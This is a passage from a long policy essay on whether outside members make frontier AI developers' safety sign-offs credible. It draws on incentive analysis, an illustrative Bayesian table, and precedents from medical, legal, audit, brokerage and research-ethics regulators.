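Competition makes it harder to rely on goodwill. When a committee delays a release, its company loses money and rivals have time to catch up, so a developer that appoints demanding outsiders is at a disadvantage against one that appoints agreeable ones. A law would reduce that disadvantage by applying the same requirement to every developer it covers, including those that declined to sign the accord. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told AP that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers. He was criticising the accord as a whole, but his point about the race also applies to its fourth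 layer.

At least one signatory disagrees with the White House about how much the accord settles. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei's view is compatible with the accord's text, which includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

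Writing the fourth layer into law word for word would achieve little, because a company could satisfy a legal duty to have an "independent committee" as easily as it can satisfy the voluntary one. Legislators would need to add a test of independence. They could also require each developer to publish who sits on its review bodies, who appointed them and how the members vote. This rule would work equally well for a nonprofit parent, a trust or an internal council, so the objection about differences between companies hardly applies to it. Customers and regulators could at least see which companies had no outside members, though the rule would not require companies to appoint any.

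Even a precise membership rule can give outsiders very little say. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI*, a proposed policy for a company that sells AI to governments, specifies a review body of seven senior staff who report to the chief scientist. Four come from the research division, two come from the division that handles government business, and one has "independent" expertise. The chief scientist appoints all seven. The independent expert may well be an employee too, and the other six can outvote them.

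## Why might an outside member make a sign-off more credible?

One independent expert whom six colleagues can outvote gives the public little reason to trust a sign-off. The case for outside members has to rest on more than their presence, and it has five premises:

- Insiders gain when their company approves a release.
- An outside member gains less.
- The outside member sees enough to judge the release.
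- The outside member can block a bad approval or expose it.
- The public can tell that all of this holds.

Even an outside member with a veto adds nothing to a sign-off's credibility if she never sees the test results. The public also needs to know what powers she has, or her presence won't increase their trust, however well informed she is.

### Who gains from a release?

Staff at a frontier developer often hold shares in the company, and they work for people who want the model released. But a catastrophe could end their careers, and some safety researchers took the job because they fear one.

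An insider who would lose money in an accident can still expect to profit from a release that is a terrible bet for everyone else. In an invented example, a release would add $2 million to an executive's shares but carries a 1% chance of an accident that wipes out her whole $50 million holding. On average she gains about $1.5 million. If the accident would do $200 billion of damage to other people, their expected cost is $2 billion. A conscientious executive would still refuse, but people outside the company can't tell whether the executive signing is conscientious.

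Outsiders can also have a stake in the company. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, on the OpenAI Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, but its founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the choice of five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

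The premise only requires that an outsider gain less from a release than an insider, though, and a fee or a friendship is usually a smaller stake than a large shareholding. An outsider might even refuse safe releases, because she would share the blame for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product. That caution would make her approvals more believable, but it would also delay models that people could have used.

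### Can an outsider see enough to judge?

OpenAI's first board gives reason for doubt. Helen Toner, a former director, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that Sam Altman once told the board that the company's deployment safety board had reviewed three variants of ChatGPT, when it had reviewed only one, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Both women voted to remove Altman in 2023, so they aren't neutral witnesses, but each described a specific event that other people could confirm or deny.

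More independence can make this problem worse. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) presents a mathematical model of a chief executive and a board that both advises and monitors him. Shareholders first choose how independent the board is. The chief executive then learns something about which project the company should pursue, and often the board won't learn it unless he tells them. If he does, he gets better advice, but the board also learns what the alternatives are. That makes it more likely to overrule him, and he dislikes losing control.

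An independent board monitors harder because its members' careers don't depend on the chief executive. Past some level of independence, the chief executive therefore does better by withholding information from the board. Shareholders who foresee this may prefer a friendlier board that the chief executive will tell more. *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a later model with a similar result. It predicts somewhat friendly boards where the chief executive starts out knowing much more than the directors, as is probably the case at frontier developers.

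Both models are about what is best for shareholders, who want good advice as well as restraint. The public mainly wants restraint from a safety review body. Adams and Ferreira suggest separating advising from monitoring, using either two boards or committees, so that the chief executive can confide in his advisers without giving his monitors information to use against him. This protects the advice, but the monitors still need a source of information that he doesn't control.

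The approval rule can also change a chief executive's incentives. In the model, he is more likely to keep the decision if he stays silent. If approval requires outside members' consent, he loses the decision, because members who haven't seen the evidence can withhold their votes. The delays after Zico Kolter's requests for more data at OpenAI worked in much the same way. But a consent rule doesn't help if executives hand over misleading evidence, and an outsider may not know which document to ask for.

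### Can an outsider stop a bad approval?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and fired Altman. After a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns. The episode is still evidence that legal power alone is not enough, because the board could not sustain its decision against opposition from employees and investors.

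Refusing a release is a much smaller step than firing a popular chief executive, and fewer people would threaten to resign over a six-week delay. But the outside member needs power over the release itself. Anthropic's trustees can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, yet Frazier had seen no explicit requirement in its share prospectus that the company defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

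A member who can't veto a bad decision can try to expose it. Confidentiality agreements may stop her from explaining what was wrong, but she can resign and name the release that prompted her to, so regulators know where to look.

### Can the public tell?

Companies "[are] not required to make very much public", as Aprill put it, so the public rarely knows what an outside member saw or how she voted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a practice used in other industries, in which independent auditors examine non-public information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. People would still have to trust that the auditors had enough access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's new outside assessors could read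 its internal Slack messages.

People can learn something about a model's reviewers without seeing the evidence on the model. A developer could publish the reviewers' terms of appointment, their rights to documents and how often they have refused to sign off, without revealing dangerous information such as how to attack a browser. The refusals matter most because they are expensive, so a company is unlikely to stage many for show.

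### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident that a release is safe enough, and then hears that the developer's committee approved it. How much more confident she should become depends on how often the committee approves safe releases and how often it approves unsafe ones. If it approves a share *a* of the safe ones and a share *b* of the unsafe ones, Bayes' rule gives

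P(safe, given approval) = 0.80*a* / (0.80*a* + 0.20*b*).

In a hypothetical set of 100 releases, 80 are safe enough and 20 aren't. A committee of insiders approves 98% of the safe releases and 80% of the unsafe ones, or 78.4 safe releases and 16 unsafe ones. The chance that an approved release is safe is therefore 78.4 / 94.4, or about 0.83. The table repeats the calculation for two other committees. All the approval rates are invented.

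| Committee | Approves safe releases | Approves unsafe releases | Belief after approval | Refusals per 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders only | 98% | 80% | 0.831 | 5.6 |
| With an informed outsider whose consent it needs | 90% | 30% | 0.923 | 22 |
| With an uninformed outsider | 95% | 75% | 0.835 | 9 |

An uninformed outsider adds almost nothing to a sign-off's credibility, because she makes the committee slightly more cautious but can't tell which releases deserve the caution. With an informed outsider, the committee is three times as likely to approve a safe release as an unsafe one, and that ratio raises the reader's confidence in the sign-off.

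The formula doesn't include who sits on the committee. If insiders approved 90% of safe releases and 30% of unsafe ones, and the public knew those rates, their sign-off would be just as credible. The credibility comes from refusing unsafe releases, so an outside seat helps only if it makes such refusals more frequent. Random refusals don't help, because a committee that decided by coin toss would refuse about half of all releases, and its approval would still leave the reader's belief that the release is safe at 0.80.

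The committee with the informed outsider stops 10 more of every 100 unsafe releases than the committee of insiders does, but it also delays about six more of every 100 safe ones. Those extra delays are worth accepting if an unsafe release could kill thousands of people, but not if "unsafe" means that the model is sometimes rude.

Suppose the reader can't tell whether the outsider is informed and thinks both possibilities equally likely. Her belief after approval is then about 0.88, so secrecy removes roughly half of the credibility that an honest developer gained from its outsider. A published refusal record would help her tell the two cases apart, since one would produce 22 refusals in 100 and the other nine. But a developer might make only a handful of major releases a year, so chance could obscure the difference for a long time.

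### Three jobs for outside members

The skills an outside member needs depend on why unsafe releases are approved. Sometimes the reviewers want the money from a release or fear the chief executive. Resisting that pressure requires independence, and an independent member doesn't need to be an expert in computer science to ask why a test that staff scheduled for three weeks ended after four days.

Other unsafe releases happen because nobody noticed a mistake. Staff might, for example, measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests in English and never test it in Korean. An expert is far more likely than a judge to catch this. Even an expert who owns shares in the developer may catch it, since most people don't like to sign off on a botched test.

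The third job is to decide whether the public should bear the remaining risk in return for what the model can do. It begins once the tests are sound and everyone agrees on the results, for example that the safeguards fail once in every 2,000 attacks. Technical training doesn't qualify anyone to make this decision for other people. Lay members suit the job best because they live with the consequences as other people do, without the profits or the professional excitement. However, they don't represent the public in the way that elected politicians do, and a company could pick lay members who share its appetite for risk.

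Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust includes Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Stubbs can presumably spot a weak statistical argument, and Bernanke has made unpopular decisions under pressure. None of the three is known for building AI models, so they would probably need help to find a subtle flaw in a model test.

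Few independent people could find that flaw without help. Only a few companies train models at the frontier, so most people with direct experience have worked for one of them and received shares in it. Many academics depend on those companies too. A developer might therefore do better to divide the jobs among several members than to look for one person who can do them all.

### Independence against information

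Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, examined most of these choices before the present committees existed. They define an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which covers more than safety review. They divide the design into five questions, about the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

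A board could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues treat release as one of the most important points to intervene. But they warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch what they miss. An outside member could therefore make a release less safe, particularly if she can only do a quick sanity check.

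The paper's central trade-off comes from the board's legal structure. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract to review the company's decisions. It is a more credible commitment because it can be more independent and the contract can make its decisions binding. It could also serve several companies and build expertise. But it takes longer to get information and learn how the company works, and few companies would agree to give it so much power. An internal board consists of employees, who know whom to ask for information and understand the company's culture. But management can disband it, and members who argue for unwelcome measures have little protection.

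Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram, is the authors' main example of an external board. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a company, and that company contracts with the members. As of 2023, the authors knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions. Even a binding contract has limits, because a company that ignores the board may only owe damages, and the developer of a model worth billions might decide to pay them.

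OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors of the nonprofit parent, so it falls between the two types and may get some of the advantages of each. Schuett and colleagues also suggest ways to ease the trade-off. Board members could sit in on research teams' meetings or build relationships with a few trusted employees. They could compare management's reports, which may be too optimistic, with whistleblowers' reports, which may be too pessimistic. They could also give more weight to internal auditors and outside assurance firms.

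The paper's discussion of membership focuses mostly on the first appointments. Google announced an external AI council in 2019 and shut it down a week later, after protests over two of its appointees. Schuett and colleagues would often have a special committee pick the first members and then let the board choose their successors. Most of the boards they looked at had between 10 and 20 members, none of whom seemed to work full time. Part-time service makes it easier to recruit experts but harder for them to study a complicated release.

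They make recommendations on voting, funding and removal, including that nobody should lose a seat over the substance of a decision. They also point out that a board may be unable to act if its quorum or required majority is too high, and that it can't respond to an emergency if it meets only when the company asks. Direct funding from the company gives the company leverage over the board.

Schuett and colleagues conclude that no single design suits every company and that an ethics board is best seen as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates what others already do. They say its value depends largely on whether its members are willing and able to pursue its mission. These are careful judgements drawn from a few cases, and the paper doesn't measure whether any board reduced risk.

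### The argument from independent agencies

A member who refuses to sign off may not get to refuse again if the chief executive can replace her. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) draws this lesson from US government bodies such as the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself with interest on its securities. A president who wants an economic boom before an election therefore has little power to pressure them.

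Caputo found nothing comparable at OpenAI. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, its membership rotated every year, and no rule protected members from dismissal. The board relied on that group and the team below it to learn of dangers. So even if every director on the safety committee was independent, the people informing them depended on the chief executive for their jobs. Protecting only the outside members would not solve this problem.

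He proposes that the board ratify appointments to the group, that the group's members be protected from removal, and that the company set aside money for their work that doesn't depend on the company's growth. He accepts that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go into useful products, and he thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that someone whom another person can dismiss at will "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". The Court overruled that decision on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. On the same day, it upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from at-will dismissal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional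 Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

Caputo's model has therefore lost much of its legal basis in government, but the ruling does little to weaken his argument about companies. The court was interpreting the president's constitutional powers, which don't limit what a developer may write into its own charter. The majority also assumed that the power to dismiss officials gives control over them, and Caputo's argument depends on the same assumption. The justices considered such control desirable in a president, who answers to voters, but a chief executive answers mainly to shareholders and directors.

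### Unearned legitimacy

Some critics think outside seats do harm, because a company can use outside members' reputations without giving them any power. Writers on AI call principles that serve mainly as public relations "ethics washing", and the same criticism easily applies to committees.

In the example, a reader who mistakes an uninformed outsider for an informed one will believe that about one in 13 approved releases is unsafe, when the true figure is one in six. If legislators make the same mistake, they may drop a law that would have done more good than the outside seat. On these numbers, an honest committee of insiders is nearly as effective as the committee with the uninformed outsider, and it misleads fewer people.

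OpenAI's council on well-being is a useful test of the charge, although it isn't a safety review body. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as advising, posing questions and helping define healthy interactions with AI. In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed a planned "Adult Mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Members feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would get around the age checks. OpenAI's age-detection system was misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults.

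OpenAI had handpicked these advisers, and they still gave it unwelcome advice, so members appointed by a company aren't always compliant. But they had no veto, and the public learned of their vote from the press. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has since postponed the feature indefinitely but says it is still coming. The advice may have contributed to the delay, or the faulty age checks alone may have caused it.

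If capable people refused to join any imperfect review body, companies would appoint less demanding people. Christiano said he was joining OpenAI's committee because the company could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", but he declined to endorse its safety practices when he joined. Outside members can try to limit how much legitimacy they lend in this way, but a disclaimer on a personal blog reaches far fewer people than the news that a prominent critic of the industry has joined the board.

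Outside members can also resign publicly if they no longer want to lend their reputations to the company. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned publicly after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Axon set up a new council later that year. According to Schuett and colleagues, it gives feedback on a limited number of products.

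## What outside-member rules do professional self-regulatory bodies have?

A profession regulates itself when its own members decide who may practise and who must stop. The usual justification is that only a surgeon can tell whether another surgeon operated badly. But surgeons may go easy on colleagues, and people who control entry to a trade can keep out competitors. As public trust in self-regulation fell, governments in Britain and the United States put outsiders on the governing bodies, and often stopped the professions from appointing the bodies' members.

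### The General Medical Council

The General Medical Council (GMC) registers the UK's doctors, sets their standards and acts against those who are unfit to practise. It dates from 1858, and doctors controlled it for most of its history. The *General Medical Council (Constitution) Order 2002* (2002), reproduced by vLex, gave it 35 members from July 2003. Of these, 19 were doctors elected by other doctors, two were doctors appointed by medical institutions, and 14 were nominated lay members, so doctors held 60% of the seats.

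That arrangement lost most of its defenders after the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. The public inquiry into his crimes criticised the GMC for putting doctors' interests ahead of patients'. Members who need doctors' votes have a reason to be lenient with them, and the inquiry saw the elected majority as part of the problem.

*The General Medical Council (Constitution) Order 2008* replaced this system with 12 lay members and 12 registrant members (people on the GMC's own register). Members may serve no more than eight years in any 20. Elections ended, and the Privy Council, a formal body through which ministers issue orders, took over appointments. The lay share rose only from 40% to 50%, so the end of elections was arguably the bigger change. In January 2013 a further order, reproduced in vLex's *The General Medical Council (Constitution)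 (Amendment) Order 2012* (2012), halved both groups to six and had the Privy Council appoint the chair too.

A council of six lay members and six registrants still governs the GMC, according to the General Medical Council's *Governance Handbook* (2026). Physician associates and anaesthesia associates, who do some medical work but are not doctors, can now also hold the registrant seats.

*The General Medical Council and its Committees, and the Branch Councils* (2020), a schedule of the Medical Act, requires that lay members have never been on the medical register. A surgeon who retired 20 years ago can't take a lay seat, even if she has become critical of the profession. The rule is blunt, but anyone can check a candidate against the register, and nobody has to judge the candidate's loyalties.

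The quorum is seven. Each group has only six seats, so a valid meeting must include at least one lay member and one registrant, but the balance could be as uneven as six doctors and one lay member. The chair has a second vote in a tie, so the Privy Council's choice of chair can decide the outcome when the council is evenly split.

The council can amend its handbook at any time, but a government order that it can't amend sets the quorum and the balance of members. The council's meetings are public by default, and the Privy Council can remove members who rarely attend.

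Doctors' registration fees pay for most of the regulator's work. Although the regulator disciplines the same doctors who fund it, an individual doctor has little leverage over it. A doctor who stops paying loses the right to practise, and because hundreds of thousands of doctors pay, losing one fee barely affects the budget.

Two public bodies can intervene if the GMC fails. The Professional Standards Authority, which answers to Parliament, reviews the performance of ten health regulators and can go to court over a disciplinary decision it considers too lenient. The Privy Council can direct the GMC to carry out a duty it has neglected and, if the GMC still refuses, can carry out most such duties itself.

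The GMC also separates the people who build a case against a doctor from those who decide it. Its own staff investigate, and a tribunal service runs the hearings under a committee of two lay members, two registrants and a chair. The government strengthened that separation after the Shipman inquiry.

### A medical regulator that might have no doctors

In March 2026 the government proposed to replace the council with a single board of up to 14 people. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026), the board would have a chair, non-executive members and some of the GMC's executives. The law would no longer reserve seats for registered professionals, although the department thought it "extremely likely" that some would be among the non-executives.

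Doctors once ran the General Medical Council (GMC), and their organisations now worry about being shut out of it. The Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh (2026) and the Royal College of Pathologists both objected that its new board could legally contain no doctors. The pathologists argued that medical expertise should be required, not optional, for the GMC's decisions on training and the recognition of specialties. The General Medical Council (2026) said it was neutral on the new board.

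The department's document doesn't mention reserved lay seats either. It requires at least half the board to attend a meeting but doesn't specify which members, so most of those present could be executives if the board had enough of them, though further rules could prevent this. The Nursing and Midwifery Council (2026) pointed out that the consultation didn't include a separate order on how board members would be appointed and removed.

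Putting executives on the board is the opposite of what OpenAI did in 2024, when it removed its chief executive from the safety committee. But the GMC's executives have no financial investment in the doctors they register, so a developer couldn't reasonably cite the GMC as a precedent for letting executives vote on their own product.

The board is still a proposal. On 3 December 2026 the government opened a second consultation, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026), which runs until 11 February 2027. It focuses on who should oversee decisions about doctors' fitness to practise.

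Veterinary regulation is changing more slowly. A committee of MPs called for a new independent regulator, but the government chose to keep the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons, which both leads the profession and regulates it. The EFRA Committee's *‘We’ll keep eyes on impact of new regs on rural vets’* reports that the government wants a clear split between those two roles and has provided for half of the board to be lay. Ministers wanted to avoid the cost and upheaval of a new body, and AI developers could give the same reason for keeping their existing committees.

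### Legal regulators in England and Wales

The Law Society once both represented and regulated solicitors, and the Bar Council did the same for barristers. A body that campaigns for lawyers is poorly placed to discipline them. Parliament responded with the *Legal Services Act 2007*, which set up the Legal Services Board to oversee the regulators and make rules that keep regulation separate from representation.

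The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for justice, appoints the Legal Services Board's chair and between seven and ten other members, who sit alongside its chief executive. The chair and a majority of the members must be lay, meaning that they have never been authorised to do the kinds of work that the law reserves to lawyers. The Board's *About the Board* lists eight members, led by a lay interim chair who used to run the Food Standards Agency.

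The Board then applied similar rules to the regulators below it. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, reached equal numbers of lay and professional members in January 2011, on its way to a lay majority (Legal Futures, *Legal Services Act*). The Solicitors Regulation Authority got its first lay majority in January 2013, the last of the front-line regulators to comply (Legal Futures, *Non-solicitors to hold sway on SRA board*). A year later, the Board decided that every new chair of the largest regulators must be lay, calling this a "workable and proportionate route to increased independence" (Manchester Law Society, *Lay chairs mandated by the LSB for regulatory bodies*, 2014).

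Some lawyers complained that the Board had no evidence for this last rule, and the Board more or less agreed. Direct evidence that professional chairs made regulators less independent "would be very unlikely to exist", it replied in a passage quoted in Legal Futures' *LSB to impose controversial lay chair requirement on regulators*, because nobody can observe what a regulator would have decided under a different chair. Anyone who demands proof before putting outsiders on an AI developer's committee will face the same difficulty, although researchers have tried to measure how outside members affect medical boards' disciplinary decisions. The Board based the rule on a reasonable principle rather than on a demonstrated improvement.

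The people who fill lay seats are seldom ordinary members of the public. The solicitors' regulator achieved its lay majority by appointing, among others, the chief executive of the Pensions Regulator, a charity chair who had already served on the board of the GMC, and Julia Black, a professor of law. They all counted as lay because the test concerns a person's licence to practise, not their knowledge. A lay member can therefore understand the subject very well. However, a fairly small circle of experienced board members can also move from one regulator to the next, and they may come to think more like regulators than like clients.

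Independence from a profession doesn't guarantee that a regulator will notice problems in time. The solicitors' regulator had had a lay majority for almost 14 years by November 2026. That month the Legal Services Board signalled closer scrutiny of it after several law firms failed, according to The Barrister's *Government orders comprehensive review of legal services*. On the same day the government announced a longer-term review of the whole system. It accepted the substance of a recommendation for a new framework by 2029 but did not commit to the date. The firms' collapse doesn't prove that solicitors would have done better.

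### The North Carolina dentists

American states license many occupations through boards made up mostly of practitioners. North Carolina's dental board had eight members when its case reached the U.S. Supreme Court. Dentists had elected six practising dentists, hygienists had elected one hygienist, and the governor had appointed one "consumer".

By about 2003, people who weren't dentists had started whitening teeth in salons and shopping malls for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mainly about the low prices and only occasionally about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters telling whiteners and their suppliers to stop, many of which warned that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, and the cheaper services disappeared. Eight of the board's ten members during the period had earned substantial fees from whitening teeth, and the one consumer member, with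 a single vote, couldn't have stopped them.

The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an illegal restraint of competition. The board argued that it was exempt from antitrust law because it was a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Court rejected that defence by six votes to three. States can restrict competition, but the Court wouldn't let private competitors use a state's immunity to pursue their own interests. If a controlling number of a board's decision-makers are active in the market they regulate, the board keeps this immunity only if state officials supervise it. The supervisor can't be a competitor in the same market, must have the power to veto or change decisions, and must actually review their substance, not just have the authority to do so.

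Under the ruling, a state could either leave dentists in charge and supervise them properly, or take control away from them and worry less about supervision, so North Carolina didn't have to appoint more outsiders. The dissenting justices thought the test unworkable, partly because the majority never said how many practitioners make a "controlling number". They also pointed out that boards of practitioners had been normal for over a century. Some states chose supervision, including Mississippi, which in 2017 set up a commission of its governor, secretary of state and attorney general to review licensing boards' rules.

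### The audit overseer and the brokers' regulator

Until 2002 American accountants largely policed their own audits of public companies. Audit firms reviewed one another under an oversight board that the profession funded. In 2000 the profession stopped funding special reviews of whether audit firms were independent of their clients. Soon afterwards Enron and WorldCom collapsed after their auditors had approved misleading accounts, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

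The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them. It has five full-time members. Exactly two must be or have been certified public accountants, which keeps accountants from outvoting the other members and ensures that some members can recognize problems in an audit file. An accountant can chair the board only after at least five years out of practice. No member may share in an accounting firm's profits.

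The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets, appoints the board's members, approves its budget and can overturn its penalties. Most of the board's funding comes from a compulsory levy on publicly traded companies, in proportion to their market value, and audit firms pay smaller fees. An audit firm that resents an inspection therefore has no practical way to cut off the inspectors' funding, the way the profession did in 2000.

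The board is much less protected from politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates brokers, and most American brokerage firms must join it. The SEC censured its predecessor in 1996 for failing to police dealers who were coordinating their prices on the Nasdaq market. The predecessor promised to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board.

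When FINRA began operating in 2007, its board had 11 public governors, ten industry governors and two seats for executives. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms so that the largest can't take all seven. FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors. A quorum requires a majority of the whole board and at least half of the public governors. This is a stronger guarantee than the GMC's rule, which ensures only one lay member.

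Having public governors doesn't exempt FINRA from government supervision either. In a 2024 case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

The table compares the five cases. The American entries describe the dental board at the time of the ruling, the PCAOB under its founding act and FINRA as it was set up in 2007.

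| Body | Outside share | Who appoints | Who pays | Quorum | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Medical Council | 6 of 12 are lay | Privy Council | Doctors and other registrants, through fees | 7 of 12 | Professional Standards Authority, Privy Council, courts |
| Legal Services Board | Lay majority and lay chair | Lord Chancellor | The legal profession, through its regulators | Not in the rules on membership | Ministry of Justice and Parliament |
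| North Carolina dental board | 1 of 8 is a consumer | Dentists and hygienists elect 7, the governor appoints 1 | Licence holders, through fees | Not at issue in the case | No active state supervision of the letters |
| PCAOB | 3 of 5 can't be accountants | SEC | Public companies, through a levy | Not in the founding act | SEC |
| FINRA | 11 of 23 are public governors | Firms elect 7 industry governors, the board fills most other seats | Member firms, through fees | Majority of the board and half of the public governors | SEC |

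### A profession compared with a single company

Professional self-regulatory bodies judge large numbers of people or firms, and most of their members have little at stake in any one case. The GMC loses a few hundred pounds a year in fees when it strikes off a doctor, whereas a developer's safety review body may cost its members' own employer billions by refusing a release. A closer equivalent would be a hospital committee that decided whether the hospital's most profitable surgeon could keep operating.

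Of the five, the North Carolina dentists had the conflict of interest most like that of an AI developer's internal reviewers, because they stood to gain personally from their decisions. But they gained by blocking competitors, which also hurt customers who wanted cheaper whitening. A lenient AI committee would more likely hurt people by approving a model it should have stopped. An outside member at a developer therefore needs enough power to delay a release. On a board of competitors, outside members also need the power to stop colleagues from blocking a rival without good reason.

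A company can rewrite the charter of its own review committee if it dislikes the committee's decisions, unless something outside the company prevents this. A doctor who disagrees with the General Medical Council (GMC) is still bound by it, and the GMC's quorum rule is useful partly because the GMC can't change it. A developer could get some of the same effect by putting its membership rules in an agreement with a state, as OpenAI did with a few of its rules in California. Otherwise, the developer may remove the lay majority the first time the committee's refusal costs it a lot of money.

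Developers would need to adapt these bodies' tests for outsiders. There is no register of AI researchers, so a developer could not use "never registered" as a test. It would have to use other checkable facts, such as whether a candidate has ever worked for a frontier developer or owned shares in one. Since so few experts have no past in the industry, the PCAOB's rule would suit a developer better than the GMC's definition. For example, a developer could require that exactly two of its committee's five members have worked in frontier AI, and that a chair from that background left the industry some years earlier. The waiting period would probably have to be shorter than the accountants' five years.

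The size of the outside share is harder to apply to AI developers. Half the seats may be enough at the GMC because the Privy Council chooses all the members, and because courts and a second regulator can correct mistakes. Half the seats on a developer's committee would be a weaker safeguard if the chief executive picked all the members and nobody could review the result. A public authority oversees each of these bodies except the dentists', and the Supreme Court treated the lack of such oversight as the dentists' central problem. The White House accord on AI provides for a committee and an auditor but has no equivalent of the SEC.

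### Would an industry-wide AI body be a closer match?

An industry-wide review body would resemble these regulators much more than a committee inside OpenAI or Google does. It would judge several competing companies, and its members wouldn't lose their jobs if one missed a launch. It could hire a permanent technical staff, which would ease the shortage of experts. It would also see whether a safeguard that failed at one developer was in use at another.

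An oversight body could work even if it covered only a few companies. Four firms audit most large American companies, and the PCAOB inspects them. But if a handful of developers paid for the body voluntarily, they would have a lot of power over it. If the six signatories of the White House accord shared the cost equally, the budget would fall by a sixth if one left. A compulsory levy would solve that problem but would require a law.

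Competition law is a harder problem. Suppose six developers' representatives agree that no company should release a certain kind of model until it has passed a test costing $200 million. That might be sensible caution or a way to get rid of smaller rivals, and the developers may sincerely mistake one for the other. The dental board lost even though it had a state law behind it. A purely private body would have a weaker claim to immunity, although an agreement on safety standards isn't automatically illegal. A majority of outside members would make abuse less likely, and government supervision would give the body a much better legal defence.

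The body would also have to choose what to approve. The GMC licenses doctors but doesn't approve each operation, and the PCAOB inspects audits after the auditors have signed them. A body that approved every frontier model before release would do something none of these regulators does. It would need access to unreleased models and dangerous test results from companies that compete with one another, and a slow decision would delay everyone.

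The Legal Services Board is a model for a more modest role. It leaves the regulation of individual lawyers to the regulators it oversees but sets rules on who may sit on those regulators' boards. An AI equivalent could define "independent member", require a minimum number of them on each developer's committee, and inspect the committee's records to see whether it ever refuses anything. Developers would remain responsible for individual releases. The recent trouble at the solicitors' regulator is a good reason to include inspections, because a committee can meet every membership rule and still miss problems.

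## What outside-member rules govern review committees inside organisations?

A developer's safety review body, unlike the General Medical Council or FINRA, belongs to the organisation it judges. So do the committees that review medical experiments, animal research, genetic engineering, nuclear safety and company accounts. American and British rules put outsiders on all these committees, but they don't always require an outsider to be present when the committee decides.

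### Review boards for research on people

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on people before it starts. The board usually belongs to the university or hospital doing the research, and it can approve a study, require changes or reject it. For research that the Department of Health and Human Services conducts or funds, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) sets out who must sit on the board (45 CFR 46.107) and how it decides (45 CFR 46.108). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has parallel rules for trials of drugs and medical devices.

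Each board needs at least five members, including at least one whose main concerns are scientific and at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. At least one member must be unaffiliated, meaning that neither they nor their immediate family have any connection to the institution apart from the member's seat on the board. The rules therefore allow a board of four employees and one outsider.

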